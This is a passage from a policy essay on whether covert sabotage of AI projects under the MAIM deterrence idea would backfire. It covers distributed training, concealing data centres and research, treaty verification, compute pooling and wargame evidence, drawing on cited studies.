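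According to Delaney, people who prefer MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should advise against pursuing level 5 security. Rivals could then see more of each other's work, and their cyberattacks would be effective enough to make missiles unnecessary. Supporters of the race should want hardened data centres, training spread over several sites and a credible threat of severe retaliation. Both groups should support research into verification and AI safety.

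In the United States, private companies will make many of these choices. Mueller expects them to resist expensive resilience measures unless they are convinced they need them, although he thinks the American industry's size and variety already make it hard to cripple. A company that has just lost months of work to sabotage should need less convincing and is unlikely to leave its systems exposed for the sake of strategic stability.

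## Whether an AI project could disperse or hide

Besides protecting known sites with blast walls and staff vetting, a sabotaged AI developer could spread its chips over more sites, so that losing one would matter less. Large developers are already doing this for reasons unrelated to sabotage. A developer could also try to hide its sites, but a big data centre is very hard to hide. Leaving the sites in plain view and hiding what the chips are doing is much easier.

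### Why developers train models in one place

During training, each chip works through some of the data and calculates how the model's weights should change. The chips then have to combine their results, several times a second according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Fast cables make this possible inside a data centre. Over a home internet connection, training a model with 671 billion weights this way would take 5,000 years, according to *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

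A single site is also simpler to run. Technicians can repair everything in one place, and the developer needs only one set of permits and one large supply of cheap power. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* adds that a single cluster can run any training method, while a dispersed one may not suit future methods.

### Two ways to train across several sites

A rich developer can lay its own fibre-optic cable between sites and keep combining results after every batch of data. Each exchange takes:

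Time per exchange = signal delay + data to send ÷ link capacity

Epoch AI analysed a hypothetical training run that uses 10 gigawatts of power across 23 sites, joined by 4,800 kilometres of cable. The model has 72 trillion 16-bit weights. Links with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable would send the weights in 0.19 seconds, and signal delay would add 0.024 seconds. The chips need about 5 seconds to process each batch, so training would take at most 5 percent longer, even if the chips stood idle during every exchange. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres.

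Developers with slow links between sites have to exchange results less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites merge their changes, which cuts communication by a factor of up to 500. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so some of the work is wasted. Going from one site to eight is equivalent to cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continues, a run on n sites needs about n^0.195 times as much compute as a run at one site, or six times as much at 10,000 sites.

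The table applies both estimates to a run that would take 12 months at one site, keeping the total number of chips the same. The last column excludes these overheads and shows the delay if an attacker destroys one site on the first day and the developer cannot replace it.

| Equal sites | Extra time with dedicated fibre | Extra time with rare exchanges | Delay from losing one site |
|---|---|---|---|
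| 2 | up to 0.6 months | 1.7 months | 12 months |
| 8 | up to 0.6 months | 6.0 months | 1.7 months |
| 23 | up to 0.6 months | 10.1 months | 0.5 months |

If dedicated fibre links the sites, dispersal protects against sabotage with little delay to training. If the sites exchange updates only rarely, a developer could easily lose more time to dispersal than to an attack. The third column probably overstates the loss for very large models, whose copies seem to drift apart less. Even so, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that training over ordinary internet links costs about three times as much as training in one place.

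Spreading a run out can also protect it from ordinary faults. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a version of the method in which groups of chips never wait for one another. A central program merges the updates that arrive in time, so one failed group does not stop the rest. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips that each failed about once a year, a chip failed every 13 seconds on average. A single cluster that could shrink to work around failures did useful work 40 percent of the time, while the same number of chips split into 16 groups did so 86 percent of the time.

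Those failures were random, whereas a saboteur would look for whatever the groups have in common. Dispersal also doesn't protect against corrupted code or data, because a shared run spreads the corruption to every site.

### The largest runs so far

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centres from communities that train models together over the internet. The companies are far ahead. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI.

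Projects that train models over the internet are growing quickly from a low base. INTELLECT-1, an early model trained this way, had 10 billion weights. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-weight model trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who needed no permission to join. Rahman calls it the largest published run based on DiLoCo, but it used about a thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI attributes to Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. In Pluralis Research's *Agora* (2026), machines from 330 contributors trained an 8.6-billion-weight model in 40 days, at 63 percent of the efficiency of a central cluster.

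The compute used in the largest training runs conducted over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models. At those rates, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, though Epoch AI doubts that such projects can gather enough chips this decade. A government or large company already has the chips, so a shortage would not stop it.

In 2025 Epoch AI expected companies to prefer single sites of up to about a gigawatt, and to disperse only when they wanted far more power than one place could supply. Companies may reach that point sooner than expected. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that the largest clusters are outgrowing single data centres, and that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks to join sites in different regions. A developer that disperses after an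 attack may therefore be following a plan it already had, as Iran may have been when it tunnelled near Natanz.

### How concentrated the chips are

Delaney calls AI compute "very centralized" and relatively easy to sabotage. That is true of a single training run but less true of a whole country's compute. At the end of 2025 the largest data centres, such as Anthropic's at New Carlisle, each held the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Destroying one such site could stop a project, but each had less than 2 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI.

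*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a newer Epoch AI count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips. The large data centres that Epoch AI had identified held 15 percent of them. The count attributes 1.12 million chips, or about 5.5 percent, to China. It does not give an American share, because it sorts chips by owner and an owner can keep chips abroad. Some of the chips have no known owner, so China may have more.

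If the two counts are comparable, China's 1.12 million chips would fill fewer than four data centres the size of New Carlisle. China would therefore have far fewer chips to disperse than the United States, and losing one large site would hurt it more.

### What gives a large data centre away

A hundred thousand H100s draw about 130 megawatts, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Only about 500 data centres in the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Almost all the electricity turns into heat, so a large site also needs cooling equipment that is easy to spot.

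Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, if nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller sites are much harder to distinguish from ordinary buildings. The threshold comes from a single study, in which image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies can probably do better.

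Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Chip sales set a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. Of the 20.2 million chips sold, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, and researchers could probably trace much of the rest. That would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, and a single owner is unlikely to have them all.

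Building and maintaining a hidden site also leaves traces. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case, a data center on the seabed. It finds that power and cooling would be manageable, but only a rich state willing to accept large costs and delays could train a leading model there. The site would be most visible during construction and maintenance, which require large shipyards and one of about 60 cable-laying vessels, whose movements outsiders can track.

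Repairs would be the hardest part of hiding a large cluster. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or one every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one every half hour. A large hidden site on land would therefore need many technicians, who would all know about it. If each of 200 workers had a 1 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be 87 percent.

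Using many small sites does not necessarily make a project safer from discovery. Suppose that N buildings could contain hidden chips, that k of them do, and that inspectors choose n at random. The chance that they miss every hidden site is about (1 − k/N)^n. To get this down to 5 percent, they need:

n ≈ 3N/k

With 100,000 candidate buildings, finding one of ten hidden sites takes about 30,000 inspections, while finding one of a hundred takes about 3,000. But smaller sites can fit in more buildings, so the number of candidates also rises.

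*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) applies this reasoning to the United States. For a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, about a fifth the size of Grok 4's, its central estimate is that a 95 percent chance of finding a hidden site within two years would require about 6,700 inspections a year. A run ten times larger would require about 800 a year, and one ten times smaller would require 40,000. For comparison, the American workplace-safety agency carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

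Electricity companies have found thousands of small hidden loads. BC Hydro, in Canada, compared the power entering its network with the power recorded by customers' meters to locate cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak. The company eventually cut the theft by more than 80 percent.

Both examples assume that investigators can trust the electricity data. A government hiding its own project would control the data and could refuse inspections. Foreign rivals would have to rely on satellites, spies and sales records. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds suppliers' records of other specialised equipment to this list, but warns that it would be hard to detect a well-hidden site with strong operational security using these methods.

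### Data centres and centrifuge plants

A centrifuge plant is much easier to hide than a large data centre. Modern commercial centrifuges use roughly 50 kilowatt-hours per unit of separative work, and a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes about 193 units. Making 20 kilograms in a year would take about 22 kilowatts on average, or 110 kilowatts with machines five times less efficient. A data centre with 100,000 H100s uses more than a thousand times the higher figure. Even so, Western leaders exposed the enrichment plant at Fordow about two years after construction began.

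Iran could also make its own centrifuges in workshops that inspectors no longer saw. Advanced chips are easier to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and only three firms make the specialised memory used with them. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading AI chips is currently infeasible. A country with a known factory could still conceal part of its output.

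### Hiding the work instead of the building

Satellites can show that a data centre is running, but not whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a new model. A finished model is a file, and a better training method may fit into a few pages of notes. A company can also use a new model for its own research for months while its customers see only an older one. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise part of this problem. According to Data Center Dynamics, they consider algorithms and data hard to control, but chips much easier because they are physical.

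The central objection to MAIM in Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is that states may struggle to tell how close a rival's project is to superintelligence, which they need to know to decide whether to sabotage it. Arnold argues that chips and data centres are poor measures of this, because progress also depends on algorithms, model designs and more efficient use of data. Progress may also be too fast for spies to keep up with, and it may be scattered across a dozen or more laboratories. Spying can itself cause a crisis, because a state watching a rival's progress may also be stealing its methods.

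A state might mistakenly sabotage a harmless project after seeing a rival stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service, or it might miss a new model design and not act until it is too late.

Arnold's main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that had needed much less money and infrastructure than its American rivals, and senior American officials said they were surprised. This is good evidence that counting chips can mislead, but weak evidence about concealment, because DeepSeek was fairly open about its work. It had already published the training compute of V3, the model on which it built R1, and it let anybody download R1. A company that kept its methods secret should be able to surprise officials more.

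Delaney is less worried that a rival would miss the signs. He expects that Chinese spies can follow work inside American projects, and thinks a sudden jump in ability would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress. His view is more convincing for projects that depend on ever larger amounts of compute than for a breakthrough known to only a few researchers, especially one whose developer had restricted access because of earlier sabotage.

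An agreement could make some hidden work easier to detect. During training, chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and exchanging results, which shows up in a building's electricity use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that a meter outside the operator's control can detect at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. Even against the best of the eight disguises tested, the meter detected 87 percent of runs within a day. In small experiments, that disguise also required roughly two to three and a half times as much compute to reach the same result.

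These results come from simulated data centres, and some other kinds of work can produce a similar rhythm. Someone must also agree to allow the meter into the data centre. Even then, the meter can show that training is taking place but not what the model has learned or how its developers plan to use it.

### Secrecy without sabotage

AI developers already keep a great deal secret. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, hardware and training compute from its 2023 technical report, citing competition and safety. Rahman therefore has to use outside estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-5, but can use the developers' own figures for DeepSeek's V3 and Meta's Llama 3.1.

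According to Arnold, leading Chinese companies increasingly publish their models, which lets foreigners examine them, but their laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate than Western ones. The companies have close ties to the government, and the Chinese state faces fewer legal limits on watching suspected spies. American laboratories are secretive about their methods, but in August 2025 Arnold called their security "shockingly lax".

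Competition, fear of misuse and ordinary counter-espionage explain these practices well enough, and there is no sign that sabotage caused any of them. Secrecy is therefore hard to use as evidence of a reaction to sabotage. A developer that stopped publishing after an attack might be protecting itself, or it might have found something its competitors would like to copy.

### What concealment costs

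Hiding an entire project would be very expensive. In Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example, the main server racks would cost over $150 billion, on top of the $90 billion for the buildings. A company could hardly raise such sums without telling investors what it was building. Electricity suppliers also worry that AI companies might go bankrupt, which Epoch AI thinks is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have historically relied on larger partners to build their data centres. A project kept secret from its partners would probably need government funding.

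A hidden model also earns no money from the public. The project would struggle to buy foreign chips if sellers or their governments insisted on knowing where each chip went, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. Recruiting would be harder too, because many researchers want to publish, talk to colleagues elsewhere and tell future employers what they have done.

The loss of time may matter more than money. Parshall uses a formula from an earlier Epoch AI study for the longest training run worth starting:

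T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of computing power per dollar, the efficiency of training methods, and spending. They are currently about 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which makes the longest worthwhile training run four and a half months. A developer planning a longer run would do better to start later, with better chips, better methods and more money. Together, these rates amount to about 14-fold growth in effective compute a year. If concealment delayed a project by a year and the project kept its original design, it would finish with about a fourteenth of the effective compute of a rival that had kept pace.

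Hiding only some of the work avoids many of these difficulties. A company can sell access to one model and keep a better one for itself without changing its building or its investors. It loses the income the better model would have earned, and some researchers may object to the secrecy, but it does not have to hide its power supply or location. A sabotaged developer is therefore much more likely to conceal its research than its data centres.

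### Less to inspect and more to suspect

Concealment could make a later AI agreement much harder to verify. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and finding those already hidden. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous AI requires less compute. If inspectors cannot find hidden sites, an agreement covers "only the compute that actors choose to show".

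The problem of hidden chips would be greatest when the agreement began. If inspectors tracked every new chip from then on, the hidden stock could not grow, but they would still have to find the chips that states had already bought or made. Inspectors face the same difficulty with Iran's uncounted centrifuges. Hidden chips eventually break, but until then better training methods let them do more, so an old hidden cluster could become more dangerous even as it falls further behind the leading ones.

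Inspectors also need a higher chance of success when the prize is large. In Parshall's account, a government that weighs only gains and penalties will cheat if:

Chance of being caught < gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A 50 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating if the gain from cheating equals the penalty, but the chance has to be 99 percent if a government values secret superintelligence at 99 times the penalty. For a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, raising the chance of detection from 95 to 99 percent would take about 45 percent more inspections. Heavier penalties would also help, though they might not deter a state that expected to gain lasting dominance.

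An inspection that finds nothing provides little reassurance when inspectors have poor access. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a government is hiding a project, and inspectors then find nothing. If they would detect such a project 95 percent of the time, the rival's estimate should fall to about 0.6 percent. If secrecy means they would detect it only 30 percent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 7 percent. Delaney warns that without confidence in each other's compliance, both sides would feel pressure to break an agreement first.

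MAIM has a similar weakness, because a state cannot disable a data centre that it cannot find. If the state knows that a project exists but not where its chips are, it may choose a broader attack, such as one on the electricity grid. Successfully hiding a project could therefore make sabotage less likely but more destructive.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that AI-assisted inspections could confirm that a project is keeping to agreed limits without revealing its code, according to Data Center Dynamics. They also propose tamper-evident cameras to confirm that declared chips stay in place. But a developer that had just been sabotaged could refuse the cameras because it suspected that cameras had helped the attackers, as Iran did after Karaj. Inspectors might then be unable to tell whether the developer feared another attack or had something to hide.

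## Whether a sabotaged AI project would speed up

Hardening and concealment would both take a sabotaged AI developer time, so it would have to work faster just to stay on schedule. Iran was able to begin enriching to 60 percent within a week of the Natanz explosion because it already had the centrifuges and the uranium. No state is publicly known to have covertly sabotaged a leading AI project, so predictions about the response have to rely on models, exercises and arguments about motives.

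### What the target's government would learn

A government that discovers sabotage learns that somebody thinks its project is worth attacking. This would matter most if the government was not yet convinced of the project's importance. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, concludes that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not yet guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley. Mazarr sees no sign that the American or Chinese government expects a sudden strategic defeat. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts reportedly expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Finding a foreign saboteur in a leading laboratory could quickly change these views.

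How much the target should revise its view of AI's importance depends on how much the attacker risked. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, preparing to disrupt a rival's technology is part of a cyber command's job even when the stakes are low. If so, malware in a data centre is weak evidence that the attacker considers AI decisive. A missile strike would be much stronger evidence, because a state is unlikely to risk war over something it thinks unimportant.

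The government also needs some idea of who was responsible. The Republic of Agora (2025) reproduces a report on games in which players responded to cyberattacks more slowly and tentatively the less certain they were that a government was behind them. A president who cannot say who corrupted a training run will find it harder to ask for billions of dollars to outpace the culprit. But certainty isn't essential, since Iran announced 60 percent enrichment before it had finished investigating the explosion.

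A government that was convinced could give its developers money, other companies' chips, and permission to skip safety checks. If a project had 12 months of work left, including two months of safety tests that held up everything else, dropping the tests would save as much time as working 20 percent faster. But in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is already leading developers to cut corners. If so, they may have fewer checks left to drop. Skipping tests would also be risky for a project that had just been sabotaged, because some of them might reveal a backdoor.

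Sarah Kreps gives a more general reason to hurry in the same volume. She thinks the main danger comes from a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when governments are likely to misjudge one another, and that faster development could shorten that period. The threat of sabotage may also encourage speed before any sabotage happens. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues argue that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could prevent the attack. A government that believed this would want to finish early, especially if it had discovered one attempt at sabotage.

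### Little speed in reserve

Leading AI developers may already be going nearly as fast as they can. The historian Niall Ferguson, writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, whose only limits are financial and physical. The companies openly treat the contest as urgent. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party and warns that the time to set the terms of the competition is limited.

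State funding could ease a project's shortage of money within months, but shortages of chips and power would take longer to fix because factories would have to make more chips and new power lines take time to build. The government could outbid other customers for the existing supply, which would help one project but leave less for others. Meanwhile, new security rules would slow the staff down.

Private investors might also withdraw, since few would want to fund a building that a foreign state had threatened to wreck, and insurers would raise their prices or refuse cover. The government could replace the lost money, but that would only restore the project's old budget. The UAE's reported response to Iran's drones suggests that a rich state may carry on, though the drones had not hit its planned campus.

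The table applies the net-delay formula to invented numbers. Sabotage stops a project for two months and destroys one month of finished work, so a developer that resumed its old pace would finish three months late.

| Months of work left | Speed-up needed to break even | Net delay if security cuts the pace by 10 percent | Net delay if the project works 10 percent faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.30 | 4.4 months | 1.8 months |
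| 6 | 1.75 | 3.8 months | 2.4 months |
| 3 | 4.00 | 3.4 months | 2.6 months |

With three months of work left, a 10 percent speed-up recovers less than two weeks. The developer would have to quadruple its pace to cancel the delay. This favours MAIM, because its sabotage would come late. The formula assumes a steady pace, but a project that was automating its own research would get faster as its models improved. Sabotage would delay those improvements too, so they would not by themselves help the developer catch up.

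China may have more political room to speed up than the United States. If AGI is not yet Beijing's main aim, sabotage could turn a moderate effort into a maximum one. The United States has more chips, but its companies are already spending heavily to build superintelligence. Sabotage would therefore be most likely to backfire if the target government had plenty of compute but had not yet decided to use it to build superintelligence.

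### A model of attacks on compute

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how long open physical strikes on AI compute would delay the United States or China. It does not cover covert sabotage, and it assumes that the target keeps racing and spends whatever it needs to stay on its building schedule. The model can therefore suggest how fast a target would recover if it responded this way, but not whether a real target would do so.

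The calculation uses effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more chips. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given result, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute. The model's author chose a value for the effective compute that a developer would need to reach a given milestone. The milestones, such as superintelligence or an AI that surpasses human AI researchers, come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

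The author takes the growth of the world's compute from a forecast by Romeo Dean and uses Epoch AI's data to estimate each country's share and how its chips are spread among sites. The author uses separate estimates for China, whose share starts at about 14 percent of the world total and falls to 9 percent by the date of the strike, assuming that China finds it harder to import chips, smuggle them or rent them abroad. Researchers need chips to test new methods, so destroying chips also slows improvements in software.

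The author then removed some of the compute, recalculated the milestone's date, and compared it with the original date. The strikes varied in size, in whether they also hit chip factories, and in whether they continued.

| Strike | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, data centres only | 50 to 90 percent of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, chip supply only | Factories of TSMC and its Chinese counterpart SMIC | A maximum delay nearly ten times as long, but little effect late in development |
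| Medium | Both of the above | A similar maximum, but the strike stays effective until later |
| Maximal | 90 percent of existing compute, then 90 percent of new compute every month, along with the factories | Much longer delays |

Destroying 90 percent of a country's AI chips would achieve little if the supply of new chips continued, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a country's compute doubles every year, so that it will add as much next year as it has now. If an attacker destroys 90 percent of the existing stock but new chips keep arriving on schedule, the country will be back to its old level in about 11 months. After three years it will have 7.1 times its original stock instead of 8 times, which puts it only about two months behind where it would have been.

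If the attacker destroys no chips but cuts new deliveries by 90 percent, the country will have only 1.7 times its original stock after three years, and will be more than two years behind. Attacks on factories therefore do more damage when most of the compute a project needs does not exist yet. Near the end of the project, the developer already has most of the chips it needs, so the attacker has to attack the data centres.

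In the strike model, the estimated delays across these scenarios range from roughly one to five years. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, no scenario produces a delay of more than three years, even if the attacker keeps destroying new compute. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues, without a simulation, that sabotage would slow AI progress but not stop it for good, because better algorithms, better hardware and distributed training will eventually let developers pass today's frontier without big data centres.

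Even three years might be valuable to a state that wanted time to negotiate or to make AI safer, but gaining them would require enormous attacks. The author expects several dozen targets, some of which might need separate strikes on several buildings or power connections. China would find this much harder than the United States would, because it would have more sites to hit and less ability to strike so far away. Destroying Taiwanese factories would also damage the supply of Nvidia chips that China's own developers depend on.

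An early attack on chip factories would cause the most delay, but at that stage a government would have the least evidence that its rival was close to superintelligence. A target that survived would probably put its project under military control and protect it better, so the attacker might delay its rival but face a more hostile opponent. The author sees this as a reason not to use strikes to gain time for safety research.

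Covert sabotage would be unlikely to destroy 90 percent of a country's chips, so none of these figures is a forecast of its effects. A saboteur would more plausibly corrupt one training run or disable one site. If the developer lost only compute, the delay should be much shorter than in the strike model. It could be longer if the attack destroyed something harder to replace, such as trust in the finished model.

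### How pooling offsets the damage

In the strike model, the target's strongest response is to give 90 percent of its surviving compute, and of any it builds later, to the leading developer, which uses all of it for AI research instead of serving customers. This nearly cancels the delay from a medium strike.

Pooling is so effective because the leading developer normally uses only a small part of its country's compute for research. Let s be its share of the country's AI compute, r the fraction of that share it uses for research, and D the fraction of the country's compute that the attacker destroys. Before the strike, the developer's research gets s × r of the total. After the strike and pooling, it gets 0.9 × (1 − D). The two are equal when:

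D = 1 − sr/0.9

The strike model assumes that serving customers initially takes 37 percent of the leading developer's compute, which leaves 63 percent for research. The shares in the first column below are invented.

| Leading developer's share of national compute | How many times pooling would multiply its research compute if nothing had been destroyed | Destruction that pooling could fully offset |
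|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 14.3 | 93 percent |
| 20 percent | 7.1 | 86 percent |
| 40 percent | 3.6 | 72 percent |

If the leading developer has a fifth of the country's compute, an attacker could destroy 86 percent of the country's chips, and pooling the rest would still give the project as much research compute as before. The gain from pooling would be smaller if the developer was already using less of its compute for customers. In the strike model, the customers' share falls to about 9 percent, and pooling could then offset the loss of only 80 percent of the chips.

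The same calculation applies to new chips. Suppose the attacker also wrecks the factories, and deliveries fall to a tenth of what they would have been. Pooling gives the developer about seven times its usual share of each delivery, so its research still receives about 71 percent of the new compute it had expected.

If the attacker hits only the factories, pooling can leave the project better off, because the installed chips all survive and the leading developer gets seven times as many for research. In an example given with the strike model, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan frightens the American government into concentrating its compute. The blockade, intended to slow American AI, would then have helped its leading laboratory.

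This is also the most plausible way for covert sabotage to backfire. Corrupting a training run leaves nearly all the country's chips intact, so a government that responded by pooling them would get almost the full gain from doing so. Seven times the compute would not make research seven times faster, because people still have to choose experiments and some steps have to wait for others. But even if research only doubled in speed, the project in the earlier example, with six months of work left, would finish half a month sooner than if nobody had sabotaged it.

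But the government would have to act very fast. If the extra chips arrived three months after the developer resumed work, the same project would finish a month late. A project with three months of work left would finish a month late even if the chips were ready as soon as work resumed. Officials would also have to take compute away from companies that had done nothing wrong, and cut off customers whose payments help to finance the industry. A country might accept this after being bombed, but a government that had only found suspicious code in one laboratory would face lawsuits and awkward questions about its evidence.

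Pooling after an attack also doesn't prove that the attack caused it. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects China to concentrate its compute anyway, in clusters of 100,000 chips or more, so that at least one Chinese laboratory can nearly match the American ones. It also expects Beijing to hide its strengths and weaknesses to make itself less predictable. If China has already done both before it is sabotaged, pooling can't speed up its work a second time, and the undisturbed schedule in the net-delay formula should already include the benefit of pooling.

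### What players did in exercises

In tabletop exercises, people play governments or companies and respond to events that a referee describes. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has observed two such games about AI, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. Players on the American and Chinese sides commonly used covert sabotage against each other's projects. The sabotage slowed both projects but did not stop them.

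Abecassis describes this as a stable dynamic. He had not yet seen a game in which spying, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he stresses that his sample was limited. If he had watched ten independent games without a halt, the true chance of a halt in each game could still be as high as about 26 percent, because at that rate ten games in a row would pass without one about 5 percent of the time.

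In the games he observed, teams kept working after an attack but progressed more slowly, which is neither a clear success for sabotage nor a clear case of acceleration. The outcome resembles Natanz after Stuxnet, where Iran repaired the damage and continued. The games may not show how long sabotage would delay a project, because the rules or the referee decide how much damage each attack does. For example, if the referee assumes that developers can always return to a recent checkpoint, even a skilled saboteur cannot stop them.

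*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises that studied what American officials might do when AGI appears, using a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants disagreed about how much time the government had to respond, partly because they defined AGI differently. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

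This gives some support to the idea that alarmed governments drop checks. But the participants were responding to the development of an AGI, not to sabotage, and bypassing procedures does not necessarily mean finishing a model sooner. The result still suggests that a target's response would depend heavily on what its leaders already believed about AI. Two governments could respond very differently to the same attack if only one thought that the winner would take everything.

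Table-top exercises draw on political and legal knowledge that an engineer's simulation leaves out. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France that used RAND's "Day After" method. Each placed 15 to 20 senior officials in the role of cabinet members facing an AI crisis. Officials of that rank know which ministries would object, which laws might get in the way and what they could explain to voters.

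Girven, also writing about RAND's AGI exercises, describes them as a way to bring feedback into a still largely speculative area of policy. They are well suited to exposing missing plans and arguments nobody has thought through. They can't show how likely a real president would be to back down, because players lose nothing if their country loses, and an afternoon's game leaves out months of lobbying and public anger. People who agree to spend a day on superintelligence may also take it more seriously than the average minister does.

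CNAS recommends that American officials rehearse when and how they might act to block a Chinese AGI project. To help settle whether sabotage would backfire, the exercise would have to continue after the attack and let a well-informed team playing China decide whether to negotiate, retaliate or seize every available chip. Running it several times, with some teams certain who attacked and others unsure, would also show whether covertness changes the response.

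### Whether the target would give way

MAIM works best if the threat of sabotage persuades a state not to race at all. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object that a state that halts its own project loses it, which is roughly the worst that successful sabotage could do. If sabotage would only delay the project, halting it would be worse than being sabotaged. The target therefore needs some other reason to stop, such as fear of a wider war or a promise that its rival will also stop.

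Abecassis similarly argues that the threat of delay alone seems too small to deter a state that hopes to gain lasting dominance, or fears that somebody else will. He thinks MAIM would have to include threats against other things the target values, which would make it more dangerous. But he concedes that leaders are often cautious. A government might decline to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on a project that somebody would probably sabotage, even if the possible gain was large enough in theory to justify the risk.

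Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. They propose that states apply it in steps, from mild to severe, and make clear which activities would provoke the harsher ones. The target would learn how strongly others objected before anyone fired a missile. It might also switch to less dangerous methods, such as keeping people involved in AI research instead of letting AI systems run it alone.

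Hendrycks and Khoja also expect this pressure to lead to negotiation. They think states are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop cheating, and the ability to sabotage gives them a way to stop it. Each side would then have a reason to accept inspections rather than live with constant attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would pursue dominance at all costs if it expected such a firm response.

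Iran's history only partly supports this reply. The Vienna talks continued after the explosion of April 2021, so sabotage need not end negotiations. But Iran responded by increasing its bargaining power, the talks never restored the nuclear deal, and the campaign against its programme ended in open war. Gradually harsher attacks can produce an agreement, but they can also lead each side to expect the next attack. Iran also faced much stronger enemies, whereas the United States and China could each do the other enormous harm.

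Delaney gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down after Chinese sabotage, largely because it would want to avoid a major war. He thinks the American public cares far more about avoiding nuclear war than about winning the race to superintelligence, and that a deal leaving both countries strong would satisfy most American aims. China would probably have to limit its own AI as well, since sabotaging American projects while racing ahead would invite retaliation. The president could present the slowdown as a response to safety concerns to avoid appearing to submit.

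The government might judge that China was bluffing, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. The government might also continue the project in hardened sites or with distributed training. Delaney thinks these measures would take long enough for China to catch up, which makes defiance less attractive even if technically possible.

Delaney describes his combined estimate of about 25 percent as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. But he counts China's sabotage as carried out only if it causes a delay of that length, whatever the United States does next, so on his figures the chance of the delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. This consists of about 25 percent in which the United States then backs down and 17 percent in which it keeps racing. He treats the estimates as largely independent, although he notes that China would be less likely to attack if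 it expected a fierce response.

The figures are one analyst's judgement about whether the United States would yield, and they don't cover how fast it would go if it didn't. Even in the 17 percent of cases in which it keeps racing, it might return to its old pace rather than speed up.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney are more doubtful that a threat of sabotage would hold a rival back. They compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence, which works because an attack is unmistakable, the attacker is usually obvious and retaliation is almost certain to succeed. None of this is assured with AI. There is also no agreement on how much progress should trigger sabotage, and a developer could rebuild a ruined data centre or move its training elsewhere.

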